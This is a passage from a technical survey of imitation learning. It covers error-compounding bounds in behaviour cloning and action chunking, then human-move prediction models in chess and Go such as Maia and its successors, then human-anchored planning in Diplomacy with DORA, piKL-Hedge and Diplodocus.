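Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that with at least three states, no method can in general avoid error that grows with H^1.5, even when the dynamics are known. They explain the proof with a four-state example.

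In a simple example, a car on a main road has a 1/N chance of reaching a junction at each step, where N is the number of recorded demonstrations. One turn earns a point at every remaining step, and the other earns nothing. The expert's choice may depend on when he arrives. On average, one recording reaches the junction at any given step, but for roughly a third of the steps none does, so the learner doesn't know which way the expert would have turned. If the car arrives at one of these steps, its turn determines the reward for the rest of the episode.

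If the expert is optimal, most of this uncertainty disappears. He would always take the turn that leads to reward, so one recording of him at the junction reveals his choice at all other steps. If the rewards were instead for the turns themselves, and the better turn changed from step to step, his choices would be unpredictable again, but a wrong guess would lose only the reward for that turn. With an optimal expert, the loss in this example falls to order H log(NH)/N, with 99 per cent probability.

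A method called MIMIC-MIXTURE applies to tasks with three states and a reward only at the final step. It picks a target state and, among the policies that copy the expert in covered states, finds one that reaches the target most often and one that reaches it least often. It then chooses between the two at random, with odds that make the learner reach the target as often as the expert does.

For example, if the two policies reach the target in 90 and 20 per cent of episodes and the expert reaches it in 60 per cent, the learner should use the first with probability (60 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 4/7. In practice, the learner has to estimate the expert's rate, and the estimate may fall outside the range from 20 to 90. Clipping it to that range would introduce an error that grows with √H. MIMIC-MIXTURE instead estimates all three rates from the same recordings in a way that keeps the probability between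 0 and 1. On average, the learner's success rate then differs from the expert's by an error of order 1/N, however long the episode is.

That is only an average over possible sets of recordings. The learner might do much worse than the expert with some sets and much better with others. If the expert is optimal, though, no learner can do better. When the average loss is 0.01 points and no set of recordings produces a gain, a loss of a full point or more can happen at most 1 per cent of the time. This is how Rajaraman and colleagues get a loss of order 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, for an optimal expert. Without assuming an optimal expert, the worst-case loss for these tasks is of order √H/N.

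The researchers say their theory extends easily to experts who are nearly optimal, but a biased expert is a bigger problem. If the best policy would beat the expert by Δ points per episode, the same argument guarantees with 99 per cent confidence only that the loss is at most 99Δ larger. A habit that lowers the expert's score by half a point per episode would weaken the guarantee by about 50 points.

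The inference at the junction would also go wrong. Suppose the instructor takes the worse turn early in a drive out of habit and the better one later. A learner who has seen only the early turn and assumes the instructor is optimal will take that turn at every step, whereas plain copying would repeat it only at the steps where he showed it. To learn the goals of an expert who isn't optimal, a learner needs some account of how the expert goes wrong.

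Even a truly optimal expert doesn't help if the dynamics are unknown. The worst-case loss is then still of order SH²/N.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

Developers nevertheless routinely use behaviour cloning on long tasks, and Foster and colleagues found three conditions under which the length does no harm. One of the candidate policies must match the expert. The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. The total reward can't exceed a fixed amount R however long the task is, as when a driver earns a single point for arriving safely.

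Under these conditions, a learner with M candidate policies and N recordings of an expert who doesn't act at random loses at most

8R ln(2M/δ) / N

with probability 1 − δ, if it trains with the usual logarithmic loss. H doesn't appear. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 8.5 per cent of R, whether a drive has 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof considers whole drives instead of single steps. The chance that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during a drive is the same whichever of them drives while the other says what it would have done, because the two drives are identical until the first disagreement. A low chance of disagreement on the expert's drives therefore means a low chance on the learner's own. Minimizing logarithmic loss keeps that chance low because the losses over a drive add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that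 the learner would have taken all the expert's actions.

In the example with the 37-point loss, the error rate stayed at 1 per cent per step however long the drive was. If the same parameters serve every step, a longer recording provides more evidence about a single rule, so the error rate per step can fall as H grows. Rajaraman and colleagues allow the expert a separate rule for each step, so a recording of step 5 provides no evidence about step 6. In Foster and colleagues' analysis, the growth with H² returns if the steps don't share parameters and every step can earn a reward.

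With shared parameters and a reward at every step, the loss grows in proportion to H, the number of steps in the task. If the expert acts at random, the learner may need a number of recordings that grows with H². "Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?" also proves that questioning the expert, as DAgger does, can't improve these bounds in general, even when every mistake is easy to correct. The paper suggests that questioning the expert probably does help in practice, and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to show why.

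In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, cloned policies did not do worse relative to the expert as the task got longer.

### Small errors in continuous actions

The argument about whole drives holds only if the learner usually chooses exactly the same action as the expert. That is possible when the choice is between turning left and turning right. But a steering angle can take any value, so the learner's prediction will almost always be slightly off, even after much training.

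*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small errors can grow exponentially. The proof uses systems that look easy to control, in which any disturbance dies away quickly with or without the expert's control. It also limits the learner to simple policies, which respond smoothly to the current state and may add the same kind of random noise in every state. Over H steps, the learner's worst-case error in use is at least on the order of 1.05^H times its error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. The value of 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

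The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would make the other unstable. The learner has too little data to tell which system it is controlling. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate the expert. A policy that follows the expert closely must destabilise at least one of the systems, where small errors then compound. A learner that knew the dynamics could rule out the unstable policies.

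The researchers tested several policies learned by imitation on a system of this kind, which they designed to be hard. Doing nothing led to larger errors than the learned policies at first, but to smaller errors than all of them by the end. The walking robot in the experiments of Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, but its loss didn't grow with the length of the task.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. If the system is unstable without the expert and the learner has only ordinary demonstrations, no method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

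### Acting on older observations

Most modern robot-learning systems use *action chunking*, predicting a short sequence of actions from one observation and carrying out several of them before taking another. This is used to reduce errors, even though observing less often seems likely to increase them.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why it helps to carry out actions in chunks, without observing in between, when a system is stable by itself. Errors grow because the learner keeps reacting, slightly wrongly, to the results of its own earlier errors. During a chunk it doesn't react, so the system's natural stability damps the deviation. If the chunks are long enough, the error in use stays within a constant factor of the error on the expert's states, however long the task is.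 Fairly short chunks are enough, but the learner has to carry them out, so predicting eight actions and then observing again after the first doesn't help.

An unstable system needs different demonstrations, so the researchers add small random disturbances to the expert's actions in some of the recordings, while recording the action the expert intended. In a car, a device would occasionally nudge the wheel, and the recordings would show how the instructor brings the car back. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't require training a policy first and then going back to the expert with questions. On a simulated running robot, it worked about as well as more elaborate methods that return to the expert repeatedly. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, whose results could get worse when the half-trained policy performed badly.

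These disturbances add demonstrations of some previously unseen states, but only states close to the expert's path. The learner would learn how to correct a small swerve on a dry road, but nothing about driving on ice.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) doubt that chunking works mainly by reducing the number of decisions. They compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated tasks from the Libero benchmark, the average success rate was 69 per cent for an ordinary policy, 89 per cent for chunking and 94 per cent for the delayed policy.

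Their explanation is that older observations look more like the demonstrations because fewer errors had built up by then. For one class of smooth systems, they prove that an ordinary policy's error can grow like 2^H over H steps. If a policy uses chunks or delays of k steps and can still predict the expert's actions accurately that far ahead, its error bound grows like (k + 1)^(H/k). For H = 20 and k = 10, the two expressions are about a million and 121.

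A delayed policy can also reproduce human habits that an ordinary policy does not. When people guided a robot to open a drawer, they paused at the handle for several steps before pulling. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that uses only the current scene cannot determine how long it has waited. It will either wait or pull, each with some probability, and may leave the demonstrated path at that point.

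Delay explains only part of chunking's advantage. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, the ordinary policy succeeded 28 per cent of the time, the delayed policy 52 per cent and chunking 75 per cent. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an averaging effect. A chunking policy learns to predict each action from many earlier observations, so it behaves like a group of predictors with different delays. When they made a chunking policy use a random delay at each step, it succeeded 72 per cent of the time.

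### When no candidate matches the expert

Foster and colleagues eliminate compounding by assuming that one of the candidate policies matches the expert. If none does, theorists call the problem *misspecified*. More recordings can then identify the best candidate, but they can't remove its remaining error.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies this case for imitation and for language models. The usual training for both can produce a policy worse than the best candidate by a factor that grows with H. The paper finds "little hope" of an efficient method that does substantially better in the worst case. It leaves open whether asking the expert would help.

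Misspecification is common when the expert can perceive more than the learner. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) study robots that have only camera images but learn from an expert with full access to a simulator. Their bound on the loss adds up, over all steps, the uncertainty that remains about the true state given everything the robot has observed. In a longer task, this uncertainty can do harm at more steps, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

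In experiments with a robot, imitation became less competitive with reinforcement learning as random noise in the robot's movements increased. The experiments also showed that the best expert to copy isn't always one trained for the conditions the robot will face. Experts trained with extra noise were sometimes easier to imitate.

### Which assumptions make the difference

The results fit together once the assumptions are set side by side:

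| Assumptions | Growth of the worst-case bound with H | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number of states, separate rule for each step, unknown dynamics | H² | Rajaraman and colleagues, 2020 |
| The same, but with known dynamics | H^1.5 | Rajaraman and colleagues, 2021 |
| Shared parameters, a candidate that matches the expert, limited total reward | None | Foster and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, stable system, simple policy | Exponential | Simchowitz and colleagues |
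| Continuous actions, stable system, long enough chunks | None | Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, unstable system, ordinary demonstrations | Exponential | Simchowitz and colleagues |

The bounds measure loss in different ways, so the table compares only how they grow. Foster and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee than Rajaraman and colleagues because their learner applies what it learns at one step to all the others. This guarantee doesn't cover the systems Simchowitz and colleagues study, where the learner can't match the expert's actions exactly. Knowing the dynamics helps in both settings where errors compound, since a learner that can predict the results of its actions can avoid those that would compound its errors.

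All these guarantees assume that the learner acts in the same conditions that produced the demonstrations. If ice appears on one drive in 10,000, a learner who loses all 100 points whenever she meets it loses an average of only 0.01 points per drive, so she can fail completely on ice and still meet a very good guarantee. If she moves somewhere with icy winters, the guarantee no longer applies.

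## Chess and Go: predicting human moves, mistakes included

A model trained to imitate online chess players acts under nearly the same conditions as they did, because the rules never change. People have played more than a billion games on Lichess, a free chess site with a public database, and they still reach new positions. Each player has a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses, so researchers can collect demonstrations at any skill level and see which of the players' mistakes a model reproduces.

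### Maia

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict a person's next chess move. Each network learned by behaviour cloning from 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band, from the 1100s to the 1900s. The average rating on the site was 1525. Maia's design comes from AlphaZero, but Maia learns from human games instead of playing against itself, and it picks a move without looking ahead.

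The researchers tested the networks on 10,000 other games from each band. They excluded the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left. Each network was most accurate for players at or slightly above the level it had learned from. For those players, it predicted the exact move between 50.8 and 52.9 per cent of the time, though positions usually offer 20 or more legal moves.

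Chess sites have long offered beginners a weakened engine, usually one limited to looking a few moves ahead. Such an engine loses about as often as a beginner but doesn't make the same mistakes. Fifteen weakened versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, matched human moves 33 to 41 per cent of the time, and all of them predicted strong players better than weak ones. The strongest version tested was the best at predicting even weak players' moves. Leela, an open-source program built like AlphaZero, reached 46 per cent at most, and its accuracy hardly varied with the player's strength.

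### Positions nobody has played before

Most positions after the opening are new, so a program that looked up what people had done in the same position would soon find no matches. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that many imitation methods need the learner to be in a demonstrated state or a similar one, which nobody can guarantee after the early game.

Maia's networks can predict human moves in new positions because those positions are made of familiar parts. For example, if the opponent has just captured a knight and the player can recapture, most people do, whatever is happening on the other side of the board.

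Time pressure is the closest thing to a change in conditions. A player with ten seconds left may move almost at random, so the tests leave out such moves.

### Progress since 2020

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026) describes Maia-3, which treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and learns which squares are relevant to each other in a given position. Its input also includes the previous seven positions.

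Monroe and colleagues compared the models on the same 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. The set comes from the makers of Allie, a model that processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text.

| Model | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia (2020), using the network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI | 53.7% |
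| Allie (2025) | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | 57.1% |

All these figures come from the same test set, so the gain of 5.5 points since the first Maia is real. Nobody knows how much more accuracy can improve. Two people with the same rating often play different moves in the same position, so no model given only the position and the ratings could predict every move correctly.

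Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, measured how much a game's move history and clock improve predictions of human moves. Otter is a smaller model for slower games, and its three versions were tested on the same 1.1 million positions, spread evenly over eleven rating bands. The version given only the board and the ratings predicted the human's move correctly 47.6 per cent of the time. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.9 per cent, and also adding the clock and the time limit raised it to 55.2 per cent. The full model beat the first version by at least seven percentage points in every band.

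These gains are probably larger than they would be for a better model. In the first five moves by each side, the full version beat the board-only version by more than 12 points, although at that stage the earlier moves can nearly always be worked out from the board alone. Much of that gain may therefore come from giving information in an easier form to a network that was using the board badly. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that including recent moves improved Maia by about three points. Monroe and colleagues also found a substantial benefit from history, but no further benefit from going back more than seven positions.

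Otter's lead over Maia-2 is even less certain. Tarun Kumar S compares Otter's 55.2 per cent with the 53.25 per cent that Maia-2's developers reported on different positions. Maia-2 scores 52.0 per cent on the Allie test set, so changing the test set can shift a model's score by more than a percentage point. For the same reason, Otter's result isn't comparable with Maia-3's 57.1 per cent.

### Which mistakes survive copying

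A setting called the *temperature* controls how an imitator picks its move. At temperature 1, it samples a move according to its predicted probabilities, and near zero it almost always plays the most likely move.

Playing the move that a model predicts as most likely amounts to holding a vote among the players in its training data. Suppose five players face the same six positions. In each of the first five, a different player makes a mistake. In the sixth, a pawn looks free but is a trap, and everyone except Eva takes it.

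| Position | Anna | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Eva | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| 5 | right | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| 6 (the trap) | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
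| Total right | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

An imitator that samples from these players averages 4.2 right answers out of 6, the same as a player picked at random. One that always plays the most common choice gets 5, which beats four of the players and ties with Eva, because the other players outvote each individual mistake. But it always falls for the trap, while the sampling imitator avoids it one time in five. Adding five hundred more players like these would not change the result.

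So a copy that plays its top move inherits the mistakes that most players of its level make in a given position, but not the rest. Chess has plenty of these shared mistakes. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a separate network to predict *blunders*, which they define as moves that lower the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. For positions that hundreds of people had faced, the network could also predict, better than simpler methods, whether a large share of them would blunder. If errors were purely random slips, the position would be much less useful for predicting them.

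Maia's top move matches good human moves more often than bad ones, though it still predicts blunders better than Leela does. Tarun Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders and attributes this to the training loss, which gives rare moves little weight. But behaviour cloning should reproduce the frequencies of rare moves too, so blunders disappear from the predictions only when the program outputs only its most likely move.

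### Outplaying the demonstrators

The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on weaker players' games outplayed everyone in their data, a result the researchers call *transcendence*. The networks received games only as text, with no board or statement of the rules, and lost a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

The models surpassed the players they imitated only at low temperature, and the researchers prove that low temperature is necessary for this in a simplified setting. If every expert is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, an imitator at temperature 1 chooses each move with the average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected reward is therefore the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best expert's.

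To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues had the network trained on players rated up to 1000 play 100 games at a temperature near zero. At each turn they compared its move with 100 moves sampled at temperature 1, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning. The low temperature raised that chance by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the voting explanation, because a weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and lose it with one blunder, so avoiding a few blunders can help a lot.

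Voting can also combine experts who know different things. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each expert is perfect in one group of positions and plays at random in the others, a low temperature yields an imitator better than any of them. In each group, the random votes are spread over many moves, so the competent expert's move gets the most votes. Abreu and colleagues list this kind of selection as one of three ways to surpass demonstrators, along with averaging out errors and combining facts that no single expert knew together. Their account doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. Voting can only select a move that some expert would have played, and Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

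According to Jacob and colleagues, the weakest Maia chess models seem to outplay the people they imitate when run at low temperature. But as the players used for training get stronger, the models improve by much less than the players do. The strongest model, Maia1900, plays clearly below the level of the players it imitates, except in bullet chess, where each player has about a minute for the whole game. In Go, models trained to imitate leading professionals had not risen above the middle ranks of expert players on online servers.

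The lack of variety in strong players' errors can explain why Maia1900 doesn't surpass them, but not why it plays worse than they do. The exception for bullet chess suggests that it plays worse because strong players calculate when they have time, while the network has to estimate the result of that calculation immediately.

### Planning with a pull toward the imitator

Jacob and colleagues tested this by letting Maia look ahead. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one path at a time. From the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score

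Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

Here Q(a) is the average result so far after move a, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and τ(a) is the probability that Maia gives a. N is the number of paths explored from this position, and n(a) is the number of those that began with a. When a path reaches a new position, Maia estimates who will win from there, and the program updates the averages along the path. After 50 paths, the program plays the move it has explored most.

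The constant c sets how strongly the search is pulled toward the human model. Suppose Maia gives move A a probability of 0.9 and move B 0.1. After 25 paths, 20 through A and 5 through B, A's average result is 0.5 and B's is 0.8. With c = 10, A scores 2.64 and B scores 1.63, so the search keeps exploring A, the move a person would probably play. With c = 2, the scores are 0.93 and 0.97, so it explores B next. The procedure approximately maximises value minus a KL penalty with weight λ of about c/√N, where N is the number of paths, so the pull also weakens as the search gets longer.

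The researchers varied c for three Maia models, each predicting players in its own rating band, and for a Go network trained on professional games. The table shows the percentage of moves predicted correctly. Its last column shows how often Maia1900 with search beat Maia1900 without it, counting draws as half a win.

| Pull c | Maia1100 | Maia1500 | Maia1900 | Go | Wins for Maia1900 with search |
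|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator alone | 51.1 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 57.8 | – |
| 10 | 51.2 | 52.7 | 53.6 | 58.1 | 72.2% |
| 5 | 51.3 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 58.3 | 79.5% |
| 2 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 54.3 | 58.5 | 88.0% |
| 1 | 49.5 | 51.9 | 53.8 | 58.1 | 92.2% |
| 0.5 | 47.4 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 57.1 | 94.4% |

At c = 2, the search made Maia1900 better at predicting human moves and a much stronger player. Removing random slips doesn't account for the extra strength, because the version with search still won 86.1 per cent of games when both programs ran at a temperature of 0.3, which suppresses most slips.

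Search improved predictions most where people plan most, among stronger players and in slower games. It added 0.2 points for the weakest players and 1.1 for the strongest. For players in the 1900 band, the gain rose from 0.8 points in three-minute games to 2.2 in games with 15 minutes a side and extra time for each move. Search also improved the probabilities assigned to moves in general, not just the choice of the most likely move.

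If the pull is too weak, the program picks the move it rates highest, even if a person would be unlikely to think of it. Its predictions then become more like those of an ordinary engine, which predicts people poorly. KataGo, a leading Go program, matched professional moves at most 43 per cent of the time. Predicting weak players requires the strongest pull, because the program soon looks far enough ahead to find moves they would not see. Too weak a pull probably also explains why McIlroy-Young and colleagues, who did not report tuning it, found that search lowered Maia's accuracy by five to ten points.

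The researchers didn't play their program against people. They infer from its results against Maia1900 that it could match players in the 1900 rating band. The imitator alone is hundreds of rating points weaker than those players.

### Engine analysis for the strongest players

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) extends the idea to stronger players. It takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely, evaluates each with Stockfish, and uses a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. The network learns from human games how much weight to give Stockfish's evaluations in each position, so nobody has to choose a single weight for all positions.

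For players rated above 3000 in blitz games, which last a few minutes, this raised accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. Between 2500 and 2800, where Matilda rarely used engine evaluations, it barely improved on Maia-3. The extra training on elite games explains little of the gain, since a version that never used an engine improved its training loss by only about half a per cent even above 2800. The engine helped most when Maia-3's top prediction failed for tactical reasons and the player had avoided it. It made predictions worse when the player departed from Maia-3's top prediction, as one would expect if some of those departures were human errors.

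An alternative explanation is that some of these players were engines. Accounts that Lichess labels as bots or flags for breaking its rules supplied at least 76 per cent of the moves in the data for ratings above 3000 before Carlson removed them. The cleaned test covers only 105 people at that level, though 91 per cent of them became easier to predict. Carlson also checked for memorised positions. In 23 per cent of the test cases above 3000, the same player had made the same move in the same position in the training data, but excluding these cases hardly changed the result.

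The Go version of Matilda showed the same pattern, with no benefit for strong amateurs and a small one for professionals. The benefit was about as large for professionals in 2014 and 2015 as in 2025. The earlier professionals played before superhuman Go programs existed, so they can't have memorised those programs' moves, and their agreement with the engine must come from their own calculation.

### Copying one player

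A model of players rated 1500 pools the habits of many people. To imitate one person, researchers first took a Maia network and continued training it on that person's games. Tang and colleagues report that this worked only with about 5,000 games, or roughly 1,000 hours of play, which fewer than 1 per cent of Lichess players have on record. With 1,000 games, the personal model predicted the player's moves less accurately than the general one.

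Tang and colleagues' method, Maia4All, needs 20 games from a new player. It builds on Maia-2, which stores a list of numbers for each rating band and uses it to adjust its predictions. Tang and colleagues first gave a separate list to each player in a varied group with long records, and trained the whole model on those players' games. For a new player, another network finds the most similar person in that group. The new player starts with that person's list, and training then changes only the list.

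With 20 games, accuracy rose from 51.4 to 53.2 per cent. Tang and colleagues call this comparable to the earlier gains from 5,000 games, though Carlson puts those at four to five points. In Matilda, the player's identity added only about 0.2 points for elite players beyond the model's other inputs. It helped club players more, and the weakest most, because they play badly in more ways. A personal list began to help after about 60 moves, or two games.

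These gains are modest because a rating already predicts a good deal about how someone plays. Maia1100 and Maia1900 choose the same move 65 per cent of the time, although the players they imitate are rated 800 points apart.

### Accuracy and style

Scoring models by how many moves they predict correctly can also favour the less faithful copy. Suppose a player opens with the king's pawn 60 per cent of the time and the queen's pawn 40 per cent. A model that always predicts the king's pawn is right 60 per cent of the time, while one that chooses between the two at random, with the player's own frequencies, is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time.

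Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, therefore tried another measure on 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Fischer and Kasparov. They represented each move by the board before and after it, then reduced this to a point on a map divided into 225 cells. They compared how often a player's and a model's moves landed in each cell using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence that is zero when the frequencies are identical.

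The measure can distinguish between players. Two sets of games by the same player never differed by more than 0.069, while games by different players always differed by at least 0.101. Training Maia-2 on each champion's games reduced the average distance between model and player from 0.159 to 0.141. Adding tree search reduced it further, to 0.101, even though accuracy fell from 45.5 to 26.3 per cent.

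Accuracy is a poor measure of style, but that doesn't mean the search made the models more like the champions. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search may simply spread a model's moves more evenly over the map, which would lower the distance without capturing anyone's style. The size of the drop in accuracy is also suspicious, because search lowered Maia1900's accuracy by less than a point even with the weakest pull that Jacob and colleagues tried. The Fischer model plays a different move from his in almost three positions out of four, so a coarse map isn't enough evidence that it resembles him.

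In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) trained models of eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, and judged them by whole games. He excluded every game the eight had played against each other from the training data. The models then played each other thousands of times, and Hanna compared their openings and results with those of 1,609 real games between the same players.

One way of personalising the models mainly brought the results closer to the real ones, and another mainly improved the match in openings. With the second method, Hanna tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight models to the eight names, and the correct assignment gave the closest match to the real openings. The models had therefore learned something about each person that carried over to opponents missing from the training data. On their own, they still played below the players' level, so Hanna used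 Stockfish to make their poorer moves less likely.

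## Diplomacy and driving: staying close to human conventions

A chess program can play well without knowing how people usually play. Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that in a balanced game of this kind, a program that trains properly against copies of itself reaches a policy that doesn't lose on average to any opponent. This guarantee doesn't hold in games where players also have to cooperate.

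Two cars meeting on a narrow road pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, and otherwise they crash. Each rule works if everyone follows it, so each is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which nobody gains by changing their own policy alone. Cars that train only with copies of themselves may settle on either rule. If they settle on the left, they will never crash in training but will crash as soon as they meet people who keep right.

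Keeping a policy close to an imitation of human drivers can determine which side of the road cars settle on. Suppose a safe pass is worth 1 and a crash 0, and an anchor policy cloned from local drivers keeps right 90 per cent of the time. All the simulated cars start on the left. In each round, every car adopts the policy that maximizes its expected reward against the previous round's traffic, minus λ times the KL divergence from the anchor. With λ = 0.2, the share of cars keeping right rises to 6 per cent, then 10, 14, 19, 30, 54 and 93, and passes 99 per cent in the eighth round. With λ = 0.1, it stays at 0.04 per cent, because the penalty is too weak to outweigh the risk of crashing as the only car on the right, even though everyone would do just as well if they all switched.

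### Diplomacy without human data

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe with 75 provinces. Supply centres are located in 34 of the provinces, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Each player starts with three or four units. On every turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold its position, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, which may belong to another player. Players can hardly win without help from others, though only one can win.

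Players negotiate privately before each turn in the full game, but in the *no-press* version they can communicate only through their moves. In a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all the players' squares. Seven equally good players would therefore average one seventh each, or 14.3 per cent.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 87 per cent over 26 games. In the seven-player game, one DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program based on human games, scored 11.0 per cent, while one SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1 per cent.

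A low score among unfamiliar players could mean only that a program is weak, so the researchers trained a second DORA with the same method but a different random seed. One DORA playing with six copies of the other scored 3.2 or 7.5 per cent, depending on which was alone. The two should be about equally strong, so the low scores more likely came from incompatible conventions. Conventions matter because an order to support an attack works only if it matches the attack exactly. Two allies may do equally well whichever of them attacks, but both have to choose the same attacker.

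Bakhtin and colleagues found that a program that started self-play from an imitator still drifted away from human play as training continued. Even a version designed to limit the drift predicted only 37.8 per cent of human orders in tests by Jacob and colleagues, compared with 29.1 per cent for DORA.

### piKL-Hedge step by step

Jacob and colleagues wanted to apply the pull toward human play while the program plans its move, as they had done in chess. Ordinary tree search doesn't work when everyone moves at once, so their algorithm, piKL-Hedge, looks one turn ahead and treats that turn as a small, separate game.

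It builds on an older algorithm called Hedge, which plays the same game repeatedly in simulation and takes no account of how humans play. An action's *regret* is the total reward a player would have received so far by always choosing it, minus the expected total from the policies the player actually used. Hedge gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its regret, so actions that would have earned more reward become more likely.

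piKL-Hedge adds the anchor policy and the penalty:

1. An imitator trained on human games proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player, where an action is a complete set of orders.
2. Each simulated player draws an action from its current policy.
3. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates what each player would have scored with every one of its candidate actions, given what the others just did.
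4. For each action a, the program updates Q(a), the average of these estimates over all rounds so far.
5. Each player's new policy gives action a a probability proportional to exp( (Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ) ).
6. After many repetitions of steps 2 to 5, the program plays according to the average of its policies over all rounds.

Here τ is the anchor policy, λ is the pull strength and κ is a number that shrinks toward zero over the rounds. Setting λ to zero gives Hedge again. The formula can use average rewards instead of regrets because subtracting the same amount from every action's total leaves the probabilities unchanged. As κ shrinks, the probabilities approach τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), up to a constant, which is the solution for a single decision with known values. But in Diplomacy the values depend on the other players, whose simulated policies are also changing.

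Suppose France can either support a German attack, as people do 80 per cent of the time in this position, or seize a supply centre for itself. After 100 rounds, the average values are 0.30 for supporting and 0.40 for seizing, and κ is 0.01. Hedge would seize the centre almost every time. With λ = 0.1, piKL-Hedge supports Germany 59 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.001, it also seizes the centre nearly always, because such a small λ favours the human choice noticeably only when two actions have nearly equal values.

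Jacob and colleagues prove that the final policy's KL divergence from the anchor is at most about D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the reward. This guarantee is loose. Scores can't exceed 1, so at λ = 0.1 it allows a divergence of 10, but if the anchor gives every candidate action a probability of at least one in a thousand, no policy over those candidates can have a divergence above 6.9. The evidence that the program plays like a person therefore has to come from tests.

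On 226 games kept out of training, the program with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitator did. Against six copies of the imitator, it scored 1.4 times what a seventh copy would. With λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5 per cent in score and 6 per cent in accuracy. In games among players drawn at random from a pool of eight programs, piKL-Hedge averaged 32.9 per cent, the best search without a penalty 31.3 per cent and the imitator alone 7.9 per cent. Most of the gain over the imitator came from planning, and the penalty added a little more. Unlike in chess, planning with a penalty didn't clearly predict human play better than the imitator did.

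### Playing against people

The next program, Diplodocus, used piKL with a fixed anchor during both self-play training and games. Its designers, Bakhtin and colleagues, also let the pull strength, λ, vary between players. When the program simulates a turn, it draws each player's λ at random from values between 0.0001 and 0.1, so some stick closely to human habits and others mostly pursue reward. It chooses its own orders with a λ of 0.0001, except on the first turn, when a stronger pull makes its openings more varied and human-like. It can therefore plan for conventional play from others while departing more freely from convention itself.

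In 2022, the team ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The programs finished as follows among the 43 participants, human or not, who played at least five games:

| Program | How it learned | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a pull toward the imitator | 27% | 1 |
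| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker pull for some simulated players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Training against players who act exactly like the imitator | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

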